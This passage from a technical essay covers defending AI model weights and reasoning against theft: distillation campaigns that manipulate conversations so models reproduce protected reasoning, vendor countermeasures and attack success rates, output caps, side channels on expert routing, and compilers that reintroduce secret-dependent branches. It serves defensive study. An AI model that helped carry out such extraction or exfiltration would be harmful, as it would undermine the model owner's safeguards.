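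Such a policy needs enforcement in the program as well as encryption. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who manipulated their exchanges with the model until it reproduced protected reasoning. They did not break the reasoning's encryption or enter a database. According to Infobae, Moonshot used a comparable method on Claude, replaying material from one session in another.

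Anthropic responded by restricting the context in which its service accepts a block of earlier reasoning. On several recent models, new accounts can no longer edit the messages, tools or instructions around such a block during a conversation. This resembles dataflow authentication, where the enclave decrypts a value only where it belongs in the computation. Both stop an attacker from moving a protected value to a place where the program would reveal it.

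Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that distillers now collect around 90 to 99% less data. The company also claims a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. In OpenAI's tests, attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rate of attacks on reasoning in the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

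Both companies measured their own defences, and they measured how much reasoning was extracted, not how capable the resulting copies were. Copiers can still train on final answers. The sources behind the Astra allegations claim that Anthropic's restrictions pushed copiers towards OpenAI. If so, part of Anthropic's reduction came from copiers switching to OpenAI, though nobody has confirmed this publicly.

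### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on the bytes that leave a machine slows theft of the weight file itself. A service that produces 1,000 tokens per second at about 4 bytes each needs to send only about 4 kilobytes of text per second. If the cap allowed no more than that, an attacker who used a bug to send weights through the same connection would need about 405 days to copy 140 gigabytes, or about 101 days if the weights were rounded to 4 bits each.

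The cap on outgoing bytes does much less to stop someone from copying the model through its answers, because it has to allow those answers. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 1,000 output tokens, the average account received under 3 megabytes. The cap also doesn't cover side channels, because the operator who watches expert routing for five days at 1,000 tokens per second receives none of that information over the network.

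The cap, like a query limit, also has to be protected from the operator. An operator who runs the firewall can raise its limit, and one who can restore an old copy of a virtual machine may be able to reset a counter stored inside it. The owner therefore needs to put the limit in attested code and keep the count where the operator cannot roll it back.

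## Carrying a proof to a running inference service

Query limits and output caps protect the weights only if the service gives away nothing except its answers. A type checker can prove this about the text of a program, but the operator watches machine code running on a particular machine. For the proof to apply there, three statements must hold for any two sets of weights, with all public data the same:

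1. The source program takes the same branches and touches the same memory addresses with both sets.
2. Whenever that is true of the source program, it is also true of the compiled program.
3. Whenever that is true of the compiled program, the operator's measurements are the same too.

A type system can establish the first statement, a proof about the compiler can establish the second, and a proof about the hardware can establish the third. A commercial service adds a scheduler, drivers and firmware, any of which can invalidate the argument.

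| Link | Strongest evidence | What the owner still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Typed source | proofs for small research languages | the programmer marked the weights as secret |
| Compiler | proofs for two CPU compilers, tests for common ones | the tests tried enough inputs |
| GPU kernels | the fixed schedule of matrix products in the source | the machine code keeps that schedule |
| Scheduler | proofs for small operating-system kernels | one user's request does not affect what another sees |
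| Driver and firmware | examination by outside researchers | the closed parts work as NVIDIA describes |
| Chip | a proof for one small arithmetic unit | a GPU's timing does not depend on the weights |

### How compilers put branches back

On an ordinary processor, programmers often replace a secret branch with a mask:

```
mask = -(cond)
result = (mask & a) | (~mask & b)
```

In binary, −1 is a row of 1s, so if cond is 1, the mask lets through every bit of a and blocks b. If cond is 0, it does the opposite. For ReLU, a is z, b is zero and cond is 1 when z is positive. The program runs the same instructions whether or not z is positive.

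A compiler has to preserve a program's answer but not its timing. Trail of Bits' *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support*, a security firm's proposal to the developers of the LLVM compiler system, describes how LLVM can undo the mask. An early stage recognizes that the code chooses between two values and replaces it with a single abstract operation called select. On Intel and AMD processors, a later stage may turn select into the conditional move cmov, and another may replace cmov with a jump.

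The proposal includes a loop that reads every entry of a table so as to hide which one it needs:

```
for i = 0 to 7:
    mask = -(i == secret)
    result = result | (table[i] & mask)
```

LLVM's C compiler, Clang, produced machine code equivalent to this:

```
for i = 0 to 7:
    if i == secret then result = result | table[i]
```

The result is the same, but the program now branches on the secret and reads only the secret entry. A data-oblivious tokenizer could contain a loop like this, and the compiler could reintroduce the leak that the programmer had removed.

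In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in cryptographic libraries, whose programmers try hard to avoid it. They compiled eight libraries with many versions of LLVM and GCC, the other common open-source compiler, for six types of processor. They ran each program in an emulator with different secret keys and compared the instructions it executed and the memory addresses it accessed.

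Of 5,716 compiled binaries, 7.5% had at least one secret-dependent branch and 6.4% at least one secret-dependent memory access. The leaks appeared in five of the eight libraries, including one whose developers had formally verified the source code to be free of them. These percentages are weak evidence of how often inference software leaks, because the study covers only cryptographic code and includes less common processors, where the problem was worse than on current Intel, AMD and 64-bit Arm processors.

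Schneider and colleagues found no way to tell from the source code whether a mask would survive compilation. In one case, moving the mask calculation into a separate function brought a leak back. Compilers also add branches to skip expensive work. Schneider and colleagues wrote a function that ignored the result of a division if a flag was set, and LLVM added a branch that skipped the division in that case.

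Compilers can also undo masking that uses random shares. *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2026) describes an encryption program that kept a secret value in two shares, neither of which revealed it alone. GCC rearranged the calculation and combined the shares in one instruction, which briefly recreated the secret. The researchers found this by inspecting the machine code and rewrote the routine in assembly language to prevent it.

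### Compilers with a proof

The usual proof that a compiler is correct does not rule out any of these changes, because the compiled program still gives the right answer. A stronger property has to cover what the program reveals along the way. Write L(P, M) for the list of branches and addresses that program P reveals when it starts from memory M. A compiler that turns P into Q is safe in this sense if

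L(P, M1) = L(P, M2) implies L(Q, M1) = L(Q, M2)

whenever M1 and M2 agree on public data. Suppose a compiler turns ReLU's mask into a jump. For z = 3 and z = −1, the source reveals the same list, but the compiled program takes different branches, so the compiler fails the test.

Cryptographers call code "constant-time" if it reveals the same list for all secrets. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, lists machine-checked proofs that this property is preserved by the compiler for Jasmin, a language designed for cryptography, and by a slightly modified version of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of ordinary correctness. Barthe remarks that, perhaps surprisingly, existing verified compilers mostly preserved it already. Jasmin's compiler does little optimization, which probably helps. According to *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025), it is designed to be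 predictable and to give the programmer a lot of control.

These theorems hold for the leakage model in their definitions. *SNIP* (2024) points out that Jasmin's original proof did not cover leaks through speculative execution. Researchers have since extended the proof to these leaks for nine of the compiler's stages. Schneider and colleagues add that programmers rarely use such compilers, because they support fewer processors and produce slower code than common compilers.

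An owner who wants to keep an ordinary compiler can use types to check the source code and then test the compiled output. *Static Enforcement of Termination-Sensitive Noninterference Using the C++ Template Type System* (Constable, 2018) presents Covert C++, a library that adds secret types to C++ without changing the compiler. The library rejects programs in which secret data influence branches or memory addresses.

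One such program compares two byte strings and stops at the first difference. If one string is a 128-byte secret, an attacker who can choose the other and count the program's steps can find the secret one byte at a time. This takes at most 256 · 128 = 32,768 guesses, instead of up to 2¹⁰²⁴.

Constable proves that programs the library accepts satisfy noninterference, treating the sequence of memory accesses as visible. For the compiled program, he provides a test that runs it on varied inputs and checks whether secrets change that sequence. One of his case studies is a nearest-neighbour classifier, a simple machine-learning method, so the approach is not limited to cryptography.

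### Constant-time support in LLVM

Trail of Bits proposes a new function for Clang, `__builtin_ct_select(cond, a, b)`, which the compiler must never turn into a branch. A programmer could use it to write ReLU as a choice between z and 0. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) reports that the function worked at every optimization level in early tests from ETH Zurich, which collaborated on the project. Schneider and colleagues also carried out their study at ETH Zurich.

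The function protects one choice at a time and does not cover division or leaks through the cache. One LLVM developer objected that the compiler could still mishandle the secret value elsewhere. Several developers would prefer a secret type inside LLVM that permits only safe operations. The compiler would then enforce much the same rules as a type checker does for source code.

Trail of Bits also states that cmov always takes the same time, an assumption about the hardware that Intel does not guarantee for future processors. The first version does not switch on the processor modes that guarantee constant instruction timing.

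The work was still unfinished in spring 2026. Alexandre (2026), in *[clang] [llvm] [ConstantTime] Native ct.select support for ARM64 (PR #166706)*, was revising the part for 64-bit Arm processors on 22 May. The general list of changes in LLVM's *Clang Release Notes* 23.1.0 does not mention the function.

*VellSSLH* (2026) builds a type checker with a machine-checked basis into LLVM. The programmer marks inputs as public or secret, and the compiler inserts protection against leaks through speculative execution. *FreeSBee* (2026) removes timing differences caused by control flow in C programs, but leaves to future work the leaks from instructions whose duration depends on their operands, which is the kind of leak Intel's AMX unit has.

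### GPU code and floating-point numbers

Jasmin generates code for Intel and AMD processors, Arm and RISC-V, and Trail of Bits lists only CPUs as its initial targets. GPU support in LLVM would not be enough for an NVIDIA chip, because LLVM produces code in an intermediate language called PTX, which NVIDIA's closed compiler then translates and optimizes again. An owner would need a proof about that second compiler or a test of the final machine code.

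A GPU also needs a different leakage model. If the 32 threads in a group take different sides of a branch, the group runs one side and then the other. If each thread computes one neuron and the program implements ReLU as a branch, the group's running time could reveal whether all 32 neurons fell on the same side of zero, even if it did not reveal the result for any single neuron.

The CPU tools are still useful for the parts of an inference program that run on the CPU. A developer could write the routine that decrypts the weight file in Jasmin and use secret types for the tokenizer. The attacks by Hornetz and colleagues on confidential virtual machines exploited table lookups in this kind of CPU code.

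Floating-point arithmetic weakens the third statement in the chain. Proofs of constant-time compilation usually assume that each arithmetic instruction takes a fixed time, or record in the leakage model that the duration of certain instructions varies. On some processors, floating-point operations take much longer when a number is extremely close to zero. A program's timing can therefore depend on the weights even if the compiler preserves every branch and memory address. Rounding such numbers to zero avoids the delay but slightly changes the arithmetic.

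Strict floating-point rules do prevent one harmful optimization. In a branch-free mixture-of-experts layer, the program multiplies each expert's output by 1 or 0. The rules forbid the compiler from skipping an expert whose factor is 0, because the output could be infinite, and zero times infinity is not zero. If programmers relax these rules to gain speed, which they can do, the compiler may skip that expert.

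### Shared batches and multiple GPUs

The theorem of Mitchell and colleagues covers one program with one set of inputs. A commercial server processes requests from many users together so that it reads the weights once for all of them. When one answer reaches its end marker, the scheduler can give its place to a waiting request. The answer's length depends on the secret weights and on one user's text, so another user's waiting time depends on them too. A proof would again require either a fixed number of steps per request or a deliberate release of each answer's length.

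Rounding can also let one user's requests affect another user's results. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, while adding the two small numbers first gives 101. GPU libraries choose kernels based on matrix size, and different kernels can add numbers in different orders. A user's scores can therefore change slightly with the number of other requests in the batch. This reveals more about how busy the server is than about the weights, but a proof would still have to account for the choice of kernel.

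Some software also compiles kernels while the service is running. *Preventing Timing Side-Channels via Security-Aware Just-In-Time Compilation* (2022) gives a separate definition of constant-time for programs compiled this way, because the compiler's decisions can depend on how the program has behaved so far. A similar problem could arise with GPU kernels, which the paper does not cover, if software timed several of them on the real weights and kept the fastest. If zeros speed up multiplication, the choice of kernel could reveal something about the weights. Timing the kernels on random numbers instead would avoid this.

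When a model is too large for one GPU, traffic between GPUs can reveal its control flow. If eight GPUs hold 16 experts each, the eight experts chosen for a token may all be on one GPU or on eight different ones. The amount of traffic on each link therefore depends on the routing, and encrypting the links doesn't hide that amount. To hide the routing, the program could send every token to all eight GPUs in messages of fixed size.

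### How much software and hardware the proofs cover

The evidence about the driver and firmware comes from outside examination. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* draws on patents and on observations of how the driver and GPU interact. It reports that the driver encrypts the contents of its requests to the GPU's control processor but leaves message sizes, counts and sequence numbers readable. It located this information by searching the machine's memory for a table whose first entry is the table's own address. These findings cannot rule out other exposures in the closed firmware.

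Researchers have proved much stronger results about small systems. Barthe describes a noninterference proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, that lets information flow only through designated channels. That rule would suit an inference service, which has to release its answers. Barthe also lists confidentiality proofs for a model of KVM, software that runs virtual machines on Linux. A confidential virtual machine is meant to protect its owner from that software, so a proof about the guest operating system would be more useful.

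Most guests run Linux, which is far larger than seL4. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C when Klein and colleagues completed its first proof in 2009. The Linux source has tens of millions of lines, mostly drivers that a given machine does not need. Even a build using only a twentieth of it would have at least a million lines, more than a hundred times as many as seL4. The GPU driver, the numerical libraries and the inference server add more code.

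The gap is at least as large in hardware. NVIDIA reports that the H100 has 80 billion transistors, while the Sequestered Encryption unit that Tan and colleagues checked is only a small part of a processor. They attribute their success to that small size and do not claim that the method works beyond such units. They write that the combined hardware and software of most secure systems easily exceeds what current proof tools can handle, so the industry still relies mainly on penetration testing, in which experts try to break in.

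### What attestation adds

Attestation shows the owner which program started, but it isn't evidence that the code or the chip is free of leaks. The hardware will sign a program's hash even if the program branches on every weight. For GPUs, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes attestation as proof of the device's identity, which doesn't rule out leaks either.

Attestation can connect a running machine to existing evidence about a particular file. The owner first compiles the inference program so that the same source always produces the same file. A proof tool or a test then examines that file, and the key server releases the weights only to a machine that reports the file's hash. *DALC-CT* (2026) argues for testing the compiled file because LLVM alone has more than a hundred optimization flags that can alter what the programmer wrote. If the program compiles new kernels after it starts,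 a hash taken at launch does not cover them, so the owner must either forbid this or examine the compiler as well.

Every update produces a new file with a new hash, and evidence about the old file does not automatically apply to the new one. Tan and colleagues cite the same problem as one reason a proof of Intel's SGX would be impractical, since any change to the design would invalidate the proof. The proof would also have to model every processor feature that exposes registers. Refusing updates is risky too, because they repair known vulnerabilities.

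Schneider and colleagues recommend that cryptographic libraries run automated tests continuously on as many compilers and processors as possible. An inference service would need the same testing, even when its source code doesn't change. LLVM began to simplify masks more aggressively in version 12, and the number of leaks in their study jumped from that version on.
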